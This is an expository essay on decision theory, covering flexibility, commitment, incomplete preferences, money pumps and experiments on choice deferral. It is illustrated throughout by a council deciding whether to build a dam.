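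Pejsachowicz and Toussaert prove that if a person who favours flexibility when in doubt is even slightly indecisive, she must favour it everywhere, even where she has no doubts. The proof relies on continuity and independence, two common assumptions in this field. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in her ranking of menus. Independence requires that if she prefers one menu to another, she still prefers it when a coin toss might replace either with the same third menu. Independence helps to explain the result because it carries a preference formed in one doubtful case over to many others.

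So a person who keeps sweets out of the house to avoid temptation, and also keeps her options open whenever she is unsure about her career, must violate one of the assumptions. Yet doing both seems sensible. The result therefore gives more reason to question independence, or to limit the rule to certain subjects, than to give up committing oneself.

The rule also works badly if the doubt will last. In *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment*, Danan, Guerdjikova and Zimper model an agent who expects to be just as unsure of her tastes when she has to choose. She ignores any option that is worse than another under every taste, and fears that she will pick whichever of the rest turns out worst. If the council reasoned like this, keeping both options would be worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−8) = −3.2, and it would do better to commit to either one today. Keeping both options is worth 6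 only if the council will know what it wants before it has to choose between them.

### Reflecting on what one values

An agent can also try to work out what she wants instead of waiting to find out. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, ask when this is worth doing before acting. In their model, an option is a coarse description that covers several finer ones. "Build the dam", for instance, covers a high dam and a low dam, which the council may never have compared. An agent reflects by splitting an option into finer versions and working out what each is worth.

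Before reflecting, the agent doesn't know what she will conclude. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values she will put on the two versions, and q the probability she will then give to the first version if she takes A. London and Mohseni assume that she thinks u₁ and u₂ might differ, and that

U₀(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂]

Here U₀(A) is the value she puts on A today, and E is the average over everything she might conclude. They call this equation the refinement reflection principle. It means she doesn't expect reflection to make the option look better or worse on average. If she expected the dam to look worse after an evening's thought, she should already value it less.

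They prove that costless reflection on the option she currently prefers then has a strictly positive expected value. This is because the larger of two different numbers is always greater than any weighted average of them, and an agent who has distinguished the two versions can take the better one instead of accepting the average. Suppose the council expects to find that one height of dam is worth 3.8 and the other 1.8, but doesn't know which is which, and would be equally likely to get either if it voted to build today. Building today is worth the average, 2.8. After reflecting, the council can choose the height worth 3.8, a gain of 1.

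Good's theorem guarantees only that free information is never harmful, whereas this one guarantees a gain, because the agent acquires a choice she didn't have before. But a council that votes to build may still be able to choose the height later, when the engineers draw up the plans. In that case building is already worth 3.8 to it today, and reflecting before the vote adds nothing. The theorem therefore gives much less reason to pause before an act that leaves the details open than before one that also settles them.

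London and Mohseni extend the idea to agents who hold several values and have no exchange rate between them. The dam may be better than no dam for power but worse for the river. With more thought, the council might find a version that is better on both counts, which it could choose without deciding how much harm to the river the power is worth. Their proof requires the agent to give such a version some chance beforehand. The result gives the agent a reason to look for one but doesn't make finding one more likely.

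In their best-known example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. At first each can only imagine dividing it or fighting over it, so whatever one gains, the other loses. Then they discuss what they want it for. The arborist wants the seeds to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind for pastries. Each can have all of the part they want, twice what they would get from half the orange.

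The example illustrates a result about bargaining under a rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash, in which the two sides choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. London and Mohseni conclude that both sides can expect to do better after reflecting, and that the expected improvement is larger the more their wants differ. Part of their proof is insecure because it relies on the claim that under Nash's rule neither side can lose when the range of possible agreements grows, which isn't true in general. The orange example doesn't depend on that claim, because each side gets everything it wants.

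### When reflection is costly or leads values astray

London and Mohseni show that when each round of reflection has a cost and is expected to bring less than the one before, the agent should continue as long as the next round is worth at least its cost. Suppose three rounds of discussion would be worth 1, 0.5 and 0.25 to the council, and each costs 0.3. The council should hold two, for a net gain of 0.9. This rule depends on the gains shrinking every time. If a first meeting of little value is needed to prepare a productive second one, the rule will stop the council too soon, as the one-step rule did in the geologist example.

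Reflection can also make an agent's values worse by her own present standards. Suppose long meetings sometimes leave the council so gloomy that it lowers its valuation of both dam heights by 4 and drops the project. The council gains 1 if it reflects soundly, but if it becomes gloomy it loses the 2.8 it could have had by building today. It should therefore hold the meeting only if the risk of gloom is below about 26 percent. Milder gloom that lowered both valuations by 1 would do no harm, because the council would still build the better version. This case violates the reflection principle, since the council expects to value the dam less, on average, after the meeting.

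Other kinds of corruption satisfy the principle. Suppose a high dam and a low dam are both worth exactly 2.8 by the council's present values. A coin toss will decide which of two lobbyists, one for each height, may address the council. Whoever speaks will convince it that his dam is worth 3.8 and the other 1.8. On average the council expects to value each dam at 2.8, as it does now, and it thinks their values may come to differ. The theorem's conditions therefore hold, and the formula gives a gain of 1, even though the council gains nothing by its present values.

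The formula counts this as a gain because it measures each option by the values the agent will have after reflecting. London and Mohseni intend the formula to apply only where reflection yields a "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses", and they set aside experiences that transform what a person wants. The lobbyists' case falls outside that limit, but the mathematics doesn't exclude it. The theorem justifies a pause only if the agent trusts her later judgement on each point, which is a stronger condition than expecting her errors to cancel out.

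### Temptation and smaller menus

Some people expect their later judgement to be worse than their present one, and for them a smaller menu can be better. In the morning, the diner described by Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, would rather have a vegetarian lunch than a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger by lunchtime. She may go to a vegetarian restaurant so that she can't order one. In their theory the value of a menu A is

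U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over the options on the menu. The function u gives the worth of an option when it is the only one available, and v gives the strength of the urge to take it. The agent picks the option with the highest u + v. She also pays a cost of self-control, which is the difference between the strongest urge on the menu and the urge for what she takes.

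Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. If both are on the menu, she chooses the vegetarian dish because its u + v is 10, compared with 7 for the hamburger. Resisting the hamburger lowers her utility by 3, so the menu is worth 7, compared with 10 for the vegetarian dish alone and 4 for the hamburger alone. If her craving for the hamburger rises to v = 8, she gives in, because the hamburger's u + v is now 12, and the menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4. Going to a vegetarian restaurant instead of one that serves both dishes is therefore worth 3 to her in the first case and 6 in the second.

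Gul and Pesendorfer's main axiom, set betweenness, requires that combining two menus never produces one that is better than the better menu or worse than the worse one. This rules out the value of flexibility that Kreps studied, since the council's menu of two was better than either option alone. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that the axiom is too restrictive, partly because it also excludes some cases of temptation. In the paper's example, someone may crave either sweet or salty food. One menu offers a healthy snack and a sweet one, and another offers the healthy snack and a salty one. The combined menu can be worse than both because it contains a temptation for either craving.

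Smaller menus can also appeal to people with no weakness of will. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) models a decision maker who expects others to judge her choice with hindsight. An official who will be blamed if her choice turns out to be wrong may prefer not to have the choice, even if she would choose well.

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people value flexibility or commitment more when deciding whether to disclose personal data. Participants could either commit to a choice in advance or decide later. Those who feared temptation had a reason to commit. When deciding early had a small cost, the odds of choosing to decide later rose to about three times the baseline, while a cost on waiting had a much smaller effect in the other direction. On average, participants valued flexibility more than commitment, but only a minority would pay for it,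 so the preference was probably weak for most of them.

In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz treated the diner as two selves who disagree, with the morning self restricting the lunchtime self. On that view, removing the hamburger is never a clear improvement, because the lunchtime self loses something she wants. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, the diner is a single agent whose preferences stay the same and who dislikes being tempted, so removing the hamburger makes her better off.

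Under the two views, the council's choice depends on how it regards its own possible change of heart. It expects, with probability 0.4, to side with the river next year and leave the valley alone. If it would respect that change, the dam would then be worth −8, and building today has an expected value of 2.8. If it regards the change as a loss of nerve, it will value the dam at +10 regardless, and building today is worth 10. Keeping both options is worth 6 either way, because the council forecasts the same behaviour in both cases. It should therefore keep its options open if it would respect the change, and sign the contract if it regards the change as a loss of nerve.

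The council may well be unsure whether it should respect a later change of heart. If r is the probability that it should, building today is worth 10 − 7.2r, which is less than 6 when r is above 5/9, or about 0.56. When r is below 5/9, the council does better to bind itself by building today, as Ulysses had himself bound to the mast before he reached the sirens.

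## Declining to choose between options that cannot be ranked

In every case so far, the council could eventually rank its options, even if it first had to wait for a survey or change its mind. Some agents can't, because their preferences are incomplete. For some pairs of options, they neither prefer one to the other nor consider them equally good. Such an agent may have a reason not to choose even if she expects to learn nothing by waiting.

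### The small-improvement test

*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) discusses an example in which someone compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law. She is unwilling to judge either career at least as good as the other, whereas an indifferent person would judge each at least as good as the other. Incompleteness is easy to mistake for indifference because in both cases the person prefers neither career.

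Improving one option slightly can help distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences. Suppose a clarinettist can't choose between careers in music and law, and the law firm then adds $1,000 to the salary. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls the improved option a *sweetening*, meaning that it is the same as the original except that it is certainly better in some respect the agent cares about. If the clarinettist was indifferent between the careers, she would now choose law. If she still can't rank them, although she prefers the law career with the raise to the one without it, this suggests that her preferences are incomplete. But she may instead have a complete ranking without knowing what it is. On another standard reading, her preferences are indeterminate, meaning that it is unsettled which ranking she has.

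A single forced choice can't show whether preferences are incomplete, as Truman Bewley explains in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), which first circulated in 1986. Someone who has picked one option will either accept or refuse a small bribe to switch. If she accepts, she looks indifferent, and if she refuses, she looks as if she preferred her first choice. Gerasimou avoids this problem by studying people who may also choose nothing. In his model, someone is indecisive between two options if she never chooses either while the other is available. She is indifferent if, whenever both are available and she is willing to choose one, she is just as willing to choose the other.

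### Why an agent may be unable to rank her options

Suppose the council's engineers can say only that the probability of the dam paying off is between 0.4 and 0.7. Building is worth −0.8 at 0.4 and 4.6 at 0.7, while leaving the valley alone is worth 0 whatever the probability, so building is better at some probabilities in the range and worse at others. A grant of 0.5 towards the dam would raise the value of building to between −0.3 and 5.1, which still includes 0. For one option to be better at every probability in the range, the council would need a grant of more than 0.8 for building or a payment of more than 4.6 for leaving the valley alone. A council that was sure the probability was 0.6 could rank the two options, and would build unless somebody offered it at least 2.8 not to.

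The council may instead know all the facts but have no common measure for the things it values. Suppose the dam would supply 20 megawatts and reduce the river's fish by 10 tonnes a year, and the council can say only that a tonne of fish matters between one and three times as much as a megawatt. Measured in megawatts, the dam's net value is then anywhere from +10 to −10.

A group can also lack a ranking even when every member has one. If three councillors prefer the dam to the undammed valley and two prefer the valley, a council that acts only when everyone agrees cannot rank the two. Gerasimou applies his model to a social planner in this position, who chooses an option only if everyone finds it at least as good as every alternative.

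In all three cases, an agent evaluates her options in several ways and the evaluations disagree, but the cases need different remedies. A survey might narrow the council's range of probabilities, but it can't determine how much a fish is worth. Karni and Vierø (2021) therefore measure the incompleteness of an agent's beliefs separately from that of her tastes.

### Keeping the default unless something is clearly better

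Bewley built his theory on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. An agent in Bewley's theory has a set of probabilities and prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every probability in the set. Bewley also assumes *inertia*, meaning that the agent leaves the default only for an option she prefers. Since building the dam is worth anywhere from −0.8 to 4.6, the council leaves the valley alone.

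The theory explains why people disagree about uncertain matters all the time but seldom bet on them, which Bewley found hard to explain otherwise. If two councillors each had a single probability for success and their probabilities differed, both would expect to gain by betting at some odds. But if one puts the chance of success between 0.4 and 0.7 and the other puts it between 0.3 and 0.5, no odds are good enough for both, because their ranges overlap.

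Choices in this theory depend heavily on the default, which for Bewley is whatever the agent had already planned to do. If the council had decided last year to build the dam, and somebody now suggested for the first time that it might not, the council would go ahead under the same rule. Two councils with identical beliefs and values could therefore do opposite things because they started with different plans. Bewley accepts this, and describes inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but doesn't follow from it. He says it would be equally rational to choose a plan that one can't rank against the starting point.

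Sometimes there is a better reason to keep a default. In *On Deciding When to Decide*, Gilboa and Wang (2017) consider an employee who doesn't know how much to pay into her pension. If a well-meaning administrator set the default to the most common choice, the employee may do well to accept it, because it carries information about what others chose. But if everybody reasons this way, they may all copy a mistake. The undammed valley is the default only because nobody has built there yet, so it gives the council no such information.

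### Permissive and strict rules

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule. An agent may take any option that is best on at least one probability in her set or, where her values conflict, on at least one weighting of them that she regards as admissible. The council may build, because building is best at a probability of 0.6, or leave the valley alone, because that is best at 0.42.

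Levi's rule still excludes some compromises. Suppose a smaller dam would bring +4.8 if it succeeded and −4.2 if it did harm. If the probability of success is 0.4, its expected value is −0.6, which is better than the full dam's. If the probability is 0.7, its expected value is 2.1, which is better than that of no dam. Neither alternative beats it on every probability, so the rule that Bradley and Steele proposed would allow it. Levi's rule excludes it because it is never the best of the three. Leaving the valley alone is better whenever the probability is below about 0.47, and the full dam is better whenever it is above about 0.42. Excluding the smaller dam seems right if the council can toss a coin, because an even chance of the full dam or no dam is better by 0.2 on every probability.

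Gerasimou's model of indecision is much stricter. The agent chooses an option only if she finds it at least as good as every other available option, and otherwise she chooses none. If the council has to decide between two designs and cannot rank them, it chooses neither.

| Design | If it pays off | If it does harm | Worth at 0.4 | Worth at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High dam | +10 | −4 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
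| Low dam | +6 | −1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

Both designs are better than no dam under every probability, but neither is better than the other under all of them. Under Bewley's rule or Levi's, the council builds one of the two. Under Gerasimou's rule it builds neither, just as Schelling left the bookshop without an encyclopedia. If the council then never returns to the question, it gives up at least 1.6.

Gerasimou's model also offers one explanation of why people who face a long list of options sometimes choose nothing. The longer the list, the less likely it is that any one option is at least as good as all the rest. This reason for choosing nothing disappears if someone adds an option that is better than all the others. Gerasimou suggests that people may choose nothing because they expect to blame themselves if they choose badly, but he doesn't claim that this serves them well. His rule makes sense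 as advice only if the agent loses little by choosing nothing or will have another chance to choose.

### Confidence and stakes

Under all these rules, the agent is either sure of a probability judgement or not. Hill lets her be more sure of some judgements than of others. He represents her beliefs by nested sets of probabilities, with a single best guess at the centre. For the council, the sets might be 0.6, then 0.5 to 0.65, then 0.4 to 0.7. The wider the set, the more confident she is that it includes every probability she should consider. She chooses an option only if it is best under every probability in the relevant set, and the more important the decision, the wider that set is.

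If the council regards the dam as moderately important, it uses the range from 0.5 to 0.65. Building is then worth between 1 and 3.7, so the council builds. If it regards the dam as very important, it uses the range from 0.4 to 0.7 and isn't sure enough to decide. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2016) describes a similar choice between building flood defences and drought defences, where one gets 100 for the right ones and 0 for the wrong ones. Hill asks whether one would rather make this choice in 1946 or in 2016. Someone could think floods and droughts equally likely in both years and still be more confident in that judgement for one year than for the other.

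The same idea applies to values. According to *Confidence in preferences* (2019), an agent should postpone a decision or leave it to someone else when she is not confident enough in the preferences it depends on, given how important it is. The council might be sure enough about how to trade off fish against power to approve a small weir but not a dam.

Hill also addresses how much an agent should pay to avoid choosing, which Bewley's theory leaves open. He assigns each level of confidence a *cost of deciding*, the psychological cost of choosing without the confidence the decision calls for. The agent avoids the choice if this cost is greater than the cost of avoiding it, and otherwise goes by her best guess. Suppose the cost of deciding about the dam is 1. If postponing costs 0.28, the council postpones. If the builder charges 1.5 to keep his offer open, the council goes by its best guess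 of 0.6 and builds.

When an agent also expects information, Hill adds the value of that information to the cost of deciding. The better geologist's opinion was worth 1.36 to a council that was sure of its estimate of 0.6, so that council would refuse to pay her 2 to make the decision herself. A council with the same best guess but a cost of deciding of 1 would accept, because 1.36 plus 1 is 2.36, which is more than she asks.

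The model explains some behavior better than it justifies it. Hill suggests that people may consult horoscopes and oracles before difficult decisions because they lack confidence, even though many of them expect to learn little. The model counts discomfort as a reason to accept the drawbacks of delay, but it is a good reason only if it reflects something real, such as how little evidence there is.

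### The money pump

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is that somebody could exploit an agent who has them. Gustafsson introduces the idea with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A dean charges him $20 for each swap to a contract he prefers, and after three swaps he has his original contract back and has lost $60. An agent with incomplete preferences can lose money in a similar way, although she never prefers what she takes to what she gives up.

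Suppose the council's chance of success lies between 0.4 and 0.7 and it follows a permissive rule like Levi's.

1. The council has an undammed valley (A), worth 0.
2. A builder offers it a contract to build the dam (B), worth between −0.8 and 4.6. The council can't rank A and B, so it may sign.
3. The builder then offers to cancel the contract for a fee of 0.5. That would leave the council with an undammed valley and less money (A−), worth −0.5. It can't rank B and A− either, so it may pay.

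The council ends up where it started, minus 0.5. It is worse off whatever the probability, and the builder can repeat the process. A council that was sure of its probability of 0.6 would also have signed the contract, but would then have refused to pay anything to cancel it, because the dam was worth 2.8.

Bewley's council is safe from the money pump because it never signs. Gerasimou's is also safe if giving up the dam counts as one of its options. It then finds neither option at least as good as the other, so it chooses nothing. The money pump is therefore an objection to choosing freely among unranked options, and people who keep the default avoid it. For an agent who chooses freely, it shows only that she might lose money. Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument as one in which an otherwise rational agent *would* pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in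 advance what offers were coming. He thinks such arguments can defend every axiom of expected utility theory, and completeness is usually one of those axioms.

### Remembering and planning

The council could avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. When it signed the contract, it turned down an undammed valley that would have cost nothing, so it should now refuse to pay 0.5 for one.

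This reply conflicts with what Gustafsson calls *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that what it is rational to do at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Imagine a second council that inherited the same contract and has the same offer to cancel, but never had the chance to keep its valley for free. Under the rule, it may pay. If separability is right, the same choices must be permissible for both councils.

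But separability is less convincing here than it is for agents with complete preferences, who may have to act against what they now prefer if they take their history into account. The council has no preference between the contract and the cancellation, so it can use its history to decide without acting against a preference. It also has a good reason to do so, since paying would complete a series of choices that leaves it worse off for certain.

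The council could also look at all the offers before accepting any. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* criticizes the standard argument for leaving out this possibility. The council would then compare three plans: keep the valley, sign and build, or sign and then pay to cancel. Keeping the valley is better than signing and paying to cancel, whatever the probability, so the council would rule out the last plan and adopt one of the others.

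Foresight alone won't protect the council, however. Suppose it expects that, once it has signed, it will be equally likely to build or to pay for cancellation. Signing is then worth between −0.65 and 2.05. The council can't rank that against 0, so it may still sign, and it may still end up paying to cancel. To avoid this, it has to make a plan and keep to it. Gustafsson argues against escaping money pumps by resolutely sticking to a plan. But sticking to the plan is less demanding for this council than ignoring the geologist would have been for the cautious one, which would have wanted to build once she said yes. This council only has to go on with a contract that it ranks no lower than the alternative.

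### Whether the replies complete the preferences

Both replies make the council behave more and more like one with complete preferences. Suppose it signs the contract and later refuses an offer of 2 to cancel it. If it refuses anything worse than what it has already turned down, it must then refuse every smaller offer, as though the dam were worth at least 2 instead of at least −0.8. If it later refuses an offer of 3, the range narrows again.

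Keeping the default when options cannot be ranked can leave the chooser worse off. Suppose the council plans to dam one of two identical valleys and leave the other alone. The government offers 0.3 if it drops the planned dam and another 0.3 if it builds one in the other valley. Taken separately, neither offer is better than the present plan on every probability, so a council that changes its plan only when it is sure of an improvement rejects both. If it accepted both, it would still dam one valley and leave the other alone, but it would have 0.6 more.

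Bewley recognises this problem. In one of his examples, a borrower ignores a small chance that somebody will offer her insurance later. When the offer comes, she has no clear reason to accept it. Yet she would have done better under every probability if she had borrowed slightly more and planned to buy some insurance if it was offered. Bewley proves that an agent can keep to her defaults without such losses if each new option is independent of everything else that matters to her, but the two valleys are not independent.

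A council that considers both government offers together will accept at least one of them. It can build in both valleys, in neither, or only in the second. Each of these plans is best for some probability between 0.4 and 0.7, so whichever plan the council picks, an observer could explain all its choices with a single probability and conclude that its preferences were complete.

The observer would describe the council's conduct correctly but mistake its cause. The council's preferences don't determine which plan it will pick, and adding 0.1 to any one plan wouldn't change that, so they still fail the small-improvement test. The replies therefore leave the council's preferences incomplete at the start, but can make its later conduct look as if its preferences were complete. This does no harm to a council that only wants to avoid sure losses, but it would matter to anyone who relied on the preferences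 staying incomplete, such as a designer who wanted an artificial agent never to develop a preference about being shut down.

### What can end the delay

An agent who waits for information has a reason to stop once it arrives or is no longer worth getting, but one who waits because she can't rank her options may have no such reason. *Deferral, incomplete preferences and confidence* explains this second kind of delay entirely by the agent's attitudes at the moment of choice. In Hill's example, a worker choosing how to invest her pension savings may already have all the information she could expect to get in a reasonable time. She may put off the decision this year because she is unsure, and next year she will be just as unsure.

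The delay ends if the options change enough. The council will build if a grant of more than 0.8 becomes available or if the value of leaving the valley alone falls below −0.8. For the patient whose illness would take her down to −5, a treatment worth between −0.8 and 4.6 is better than the default on every probability, so under Bewley's rule the doctor should begin at once. If the default will get worse only gradually, the agent should count the whole decline when valuing it today. Otherwise she will wait until the losses have already happened.

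Information can still help, even though it isn't the reason for the delay. If the better geologist says yes, the council's range rises from 0.4–0.7 to about 0.73–0.90, and building is better across the whole range. If she says no, the range falls to about 0.14–0.37, and leaving the valley alone is better across the whole range. Even the weaker geologist, whose opinion was worth nothing to a council sure of its 0.6, could help. A yes from her would raise the range to 0.5–0.78, enough to justify building, but a no would leave the council undecided. Some evidence can instead widen the range, an effect called dilation.

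On Hill's theory, the council could also consider a test dam a tenth of the size. On the widest range, the test dam is worth between −0.08 and 0.46. Because less is at stake, the council might instead use the narrower range from 0.5 to 0.65, on which the test dam is worth between 0.1 and 0.37, and build it. This is sensible if the test dam is a separate decision. But if the council approves ten of them one after another, it will have built the equivalent of the full dam without the confidence that the full dam required.

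If none of this settles the matter, a deadline can force a choice. Gerasimou extends his model to a second period in which the agent must choose. She keeps every judgement she was already willing to act on and completes the rest of her ranking, for instance by narrowing her beliefs to a single probability. But the deadline gives the council no reason to settle on 0.6 rather than 0.42, even though which number it settles on determines whether it builds.

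*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) describes a strategy for such cases that uses only the beliefs the agent holds with enough confidence. If the council had to vote tonight, it could follow this strategy by applying the cautious rule of gamma-maximin to the range from 0.4 to 0.7. Building is worth −0.8 at worst on that range and leaving the valley alone is worth 0, so the council would reject the dam. If it used its best guess instead, as in Hill's model of costly delay, building would be worth 2.8 and the council would approve the dam.

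## Telling reasoned delay from avoidance

A council that postpones its vote on a dam may be waiting for a survey, keeping an option open or struggling to compare the value of fish with the value of electricity. Its members may also just dislike deciding. An observer sees the same postponed vote in every case, and the councillors may not know their own reason. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on why people put off choices, though some of the best-known results now look weaker.

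### Paying for news that may change nothing

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) asked students to imagine that they had just sat a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer would expire before the exam result came out, but for $5 they could keep it open until afterwards. Some students read that they had passed, some that they had failed, and some that they didn't yet know.

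| What the students knew | Buy | Don't buy | Pay $5 to keep the offer open |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| They had failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| The result was not out | 32% | 7% | 61% |

More than half of the students who knew their exam result bought the holiday, whether they had passed or failed. But most of those who didn't know their result would pay to put off the decision until they did. Tversky and Shafir suggested that people want a clear reason for what they do. A student who has passed can take the holiday to celebrate, and one who has failed can take it to recover, but a student who doesn't know the result has neither reason yet.

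FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this work, by Ziano and colleagues in 2021. The holiday effect was slightly larger than in the original, at 0.30 compared with 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attempt did not reproduce a companion finding that people were less willing to repeat a gamble when they didn't know the result of the first round than when they knew they had won or knew they had lost.

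The percentages describe groups, so they can't show that any particular student wasted $5. Tversky and Shafir also gave both versions to 123 other students, and about a third would have bought the holiday after one result but not after the other, so they had a use for the news. About 30 percent of the students who already knew their result would also pay to wait, so they must have wanted the time for something else. If no student belonged to both groups, the two groups could account for all of the 61 percent. Some overlap is likely, so some students were probably willing to pay for useless news, but we can't tell from the survey how many.

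### Difficult choices and important ones

In another study from 1992, Tversky and Shafir described a one-day sale at an electronics shop. When the shop had only a cheap Sony CD player, 34 percent of people said they would wait to learn more about other models. When it also had a better Aiwa player at a higher price, 46 percent would wait. When the second player was instead clearly worse than the Sony, only 24 percent would. Tversky and Shafir concluded that people postpone more when their options conflict, meaning each is better in some respect.

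Later work has made this much less certain. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* reanalyzes the published data and adds 40 replications, some exact and some looser, with a total of 26,703 participants. The results cast doubt on the effect in each of its usual forms. Conflict may still lead some people to delay on some occasions, but the difficulty of a choice is a weaker explanation for delay than it seemed in 1992.

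If conflict is what holds people back, a deadline might get them to decide. In *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis report five studies in which time pressure made people postpone less when conflict was high, but not when it was low. They think that people in a hurry turn to simpler rules, which don't let a strength in one respect make up for a weakness in another. If so, a deadline might lead people to decide without helping them decide better. The finding also calls for some caution because the effect of conflict itself is in doubt.

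The importance of a decision may matter more. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* describes seven experiments in which people postponed important decisions more often than unimportant ones, whether or not the options conflicted. They did so even in an experiment where waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. Importance made no difference in a choice where one option was clearly better than the rest.

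This is roughly how people should behave according to Hill's theory. The more important a decision is, the more confidence they need in order to choose, and they are more likely to have it when one option is clearly better. But the theory doesn't imply that waiting will make them more confident. A council that has put the dam last on every agenda because it matters so much should still ask what it expects to be different next month.

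### When people are free not to choose

Most of these studies asked about imaginary purchases, but Costa-Gomes and colleagues used real headsets. They showed each participant 26 sets of two to five headsets, drawn from the same five models. Some participants had to pick one from every set, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one set at random for each person, who made a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset they chose. Winners paid £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second if they had postponed the choice from that set, and £4 or £6 if they switched from one headset to another.

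A person's choices are consistent if a single ranking of the headsets could explain them all. Choices were consistent for 57 percent of the 128 people who had to choose and 71 percent of the 154 who didn't have to. The difference is statistically significant when the two experiments are combined (p = 0.018) but not in either one alone. A third experiment, with lotteries instead of headsets, found no overall difference.

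People who skip some choices also have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To allow for this, the researchers simulated people choosing at random from the same sets and subtracted the share who were consistent by luck. This shrank the gap from 14 percentage points to about 4. The gap was widest among the third of participants who scored as most indecisive on a questionnaire. Without the correction for luck, 47 percent of them were consistent if they had to choose and 78 percent if they didn't. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70 and 72 percent.

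About a third of the people who could postpone choosing did so at least once. Gerasimou's model of incomplete preferences, which lets people choose nothing, fitted more than 80 percent of these postponers better than utility maximisation did. This is limited evidence for his model, because utility maximisation doesn't allow postponing, so every postponement counts against it. His model fitted 30 percent of the postponers perfectly.

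Participants don't seem to have postponed mainly in the hope of learning something. They postponed about as often in the second experiment, where they got no new information, as in the first, where they could try out the headsets before their final choice. But they may have been paying to avoid a larger fee later. In the second experiment, anyone who saw a one-in-ten chance of paying £6 to switch later would expect to save money by paying 50p to wait. Each postponement also cost only about half a penny on average, because a participant paid only if the draw picked that set and she won a headset.

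*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) tried to separate people who are undecided from people who are indifferent. Its 273 participants faced 50 sets of two to four options, each a pair of £10 gift cards, and could select as many options as they liked. About half could also postpone choosing for 30p. Someone who takes both of two options is probably indifferent, while someone who takes neither is probably undecided.

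Taking both options can also hide indecision, which a third option may reveal. Suppose a person offered A and B takes both. Offered A and C, she takes only C, but offered B and C, she takes both. She can't have been indifferent between A and B, because then she would have preferred C to B as well.

In a summary of the data from May 2026, Gerasimou reports that utility maximisation best explains 33 percent of the participants and incomplete preferences 22 percent, while none of his models explains the remaining 45 percent well. Nearly two thirds of the people with incomplete preferences showed separate patterns of indifference and indecision. Nearly 13 percent of the participants who were free to postpone again were perfectly consistent, compared with 4 percent of those who weren't. Luck doesn't explain this gap, because none of the simulated random choosers were consistent.

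Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, gives a reason to interpret such patterns cautiously. He studied people who chose a mixture of two options instead of picking one, which some economists take as a sign of incomplete preferences. Most of this behaviour fit stochastic choice, in which a person's choices vary at random, and incomplete preferences accounted for only a small part of it. Someone who hesitates between two options may therefore have no ranking of them, or may have one that she applies unreliably. Neither experiment on postponing shows that the delay led people to choose a better headset or gift card.

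### Long lists

People also blame delay on having too many options, but the evidence is mixed. In an experiment from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that about 30 percent of shoppers who stopped at a grocery shop's tasting table bought a jam when the table had 6 jams, compared with 3 percent when it had 24. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments on choice overload in 2010, they found an average effect of almost zero (0.02 standard deviations). Results varied a great deal, so long lists may discourage some people and attract others.

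A second meta-analysis, by Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman in 2015, tried to explain the variation. It found that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the task is hard, people don't know what they want, or they want to decide with as little effort as possible. With so many conditions, a person can nearly always find one that fits a given delay, so the length of a list is weak evidence about why somebody hasn't chosen from it.

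The experiments on postponing do not support the idea either. The number of headsets in a set made no measurable difference to how often people postponed. With gift cards, people postponed 12 percent of choices between two options, 7 percent of those among three and 4 percent of those among four. This decline also conflicts with Gerasimou's explanation of why people choose nothing from long lists. The design may partly explain the result, because the sets were short and participants often had to scroll past all the options to reach the button for postponing.

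### Harm by omission and the pull of the default

A council that delays may be giving less weight to the harm of waiting than to the harm of acting. Psychologists call this omission bias. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about a vaccine against a disease that killed 10 in every 10,000 children. The vaccine would also kill some children, and many people refused it even if it would kill fewer than the disease.

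In 2022, Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman combined 21 samples and found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for blame and moral judgement than for decisions, and some checks suggested that journals had favoured positive results. Earlier, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb found little sign of the bias in vaccination choices when they changed how they asked the question. The evidence therefore supports suspecting omission bias in officials who expect blame for building a bad dam but not for failing to build one, but it doesn't support assuming that everyone who waits has this bias.

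Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the existing one. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser (1988) described the same options to people in different ways. People chose an option most often when it was described as the existing arrangement, and least often when another option was. Real defaults can also have large effects. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies and found that making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, though the effect varied widely. These studies measure how strongly defaults attract people, but not whether people are wrong to keep them. People may keep a default because changing it is a nuisance or because they take it as advice.

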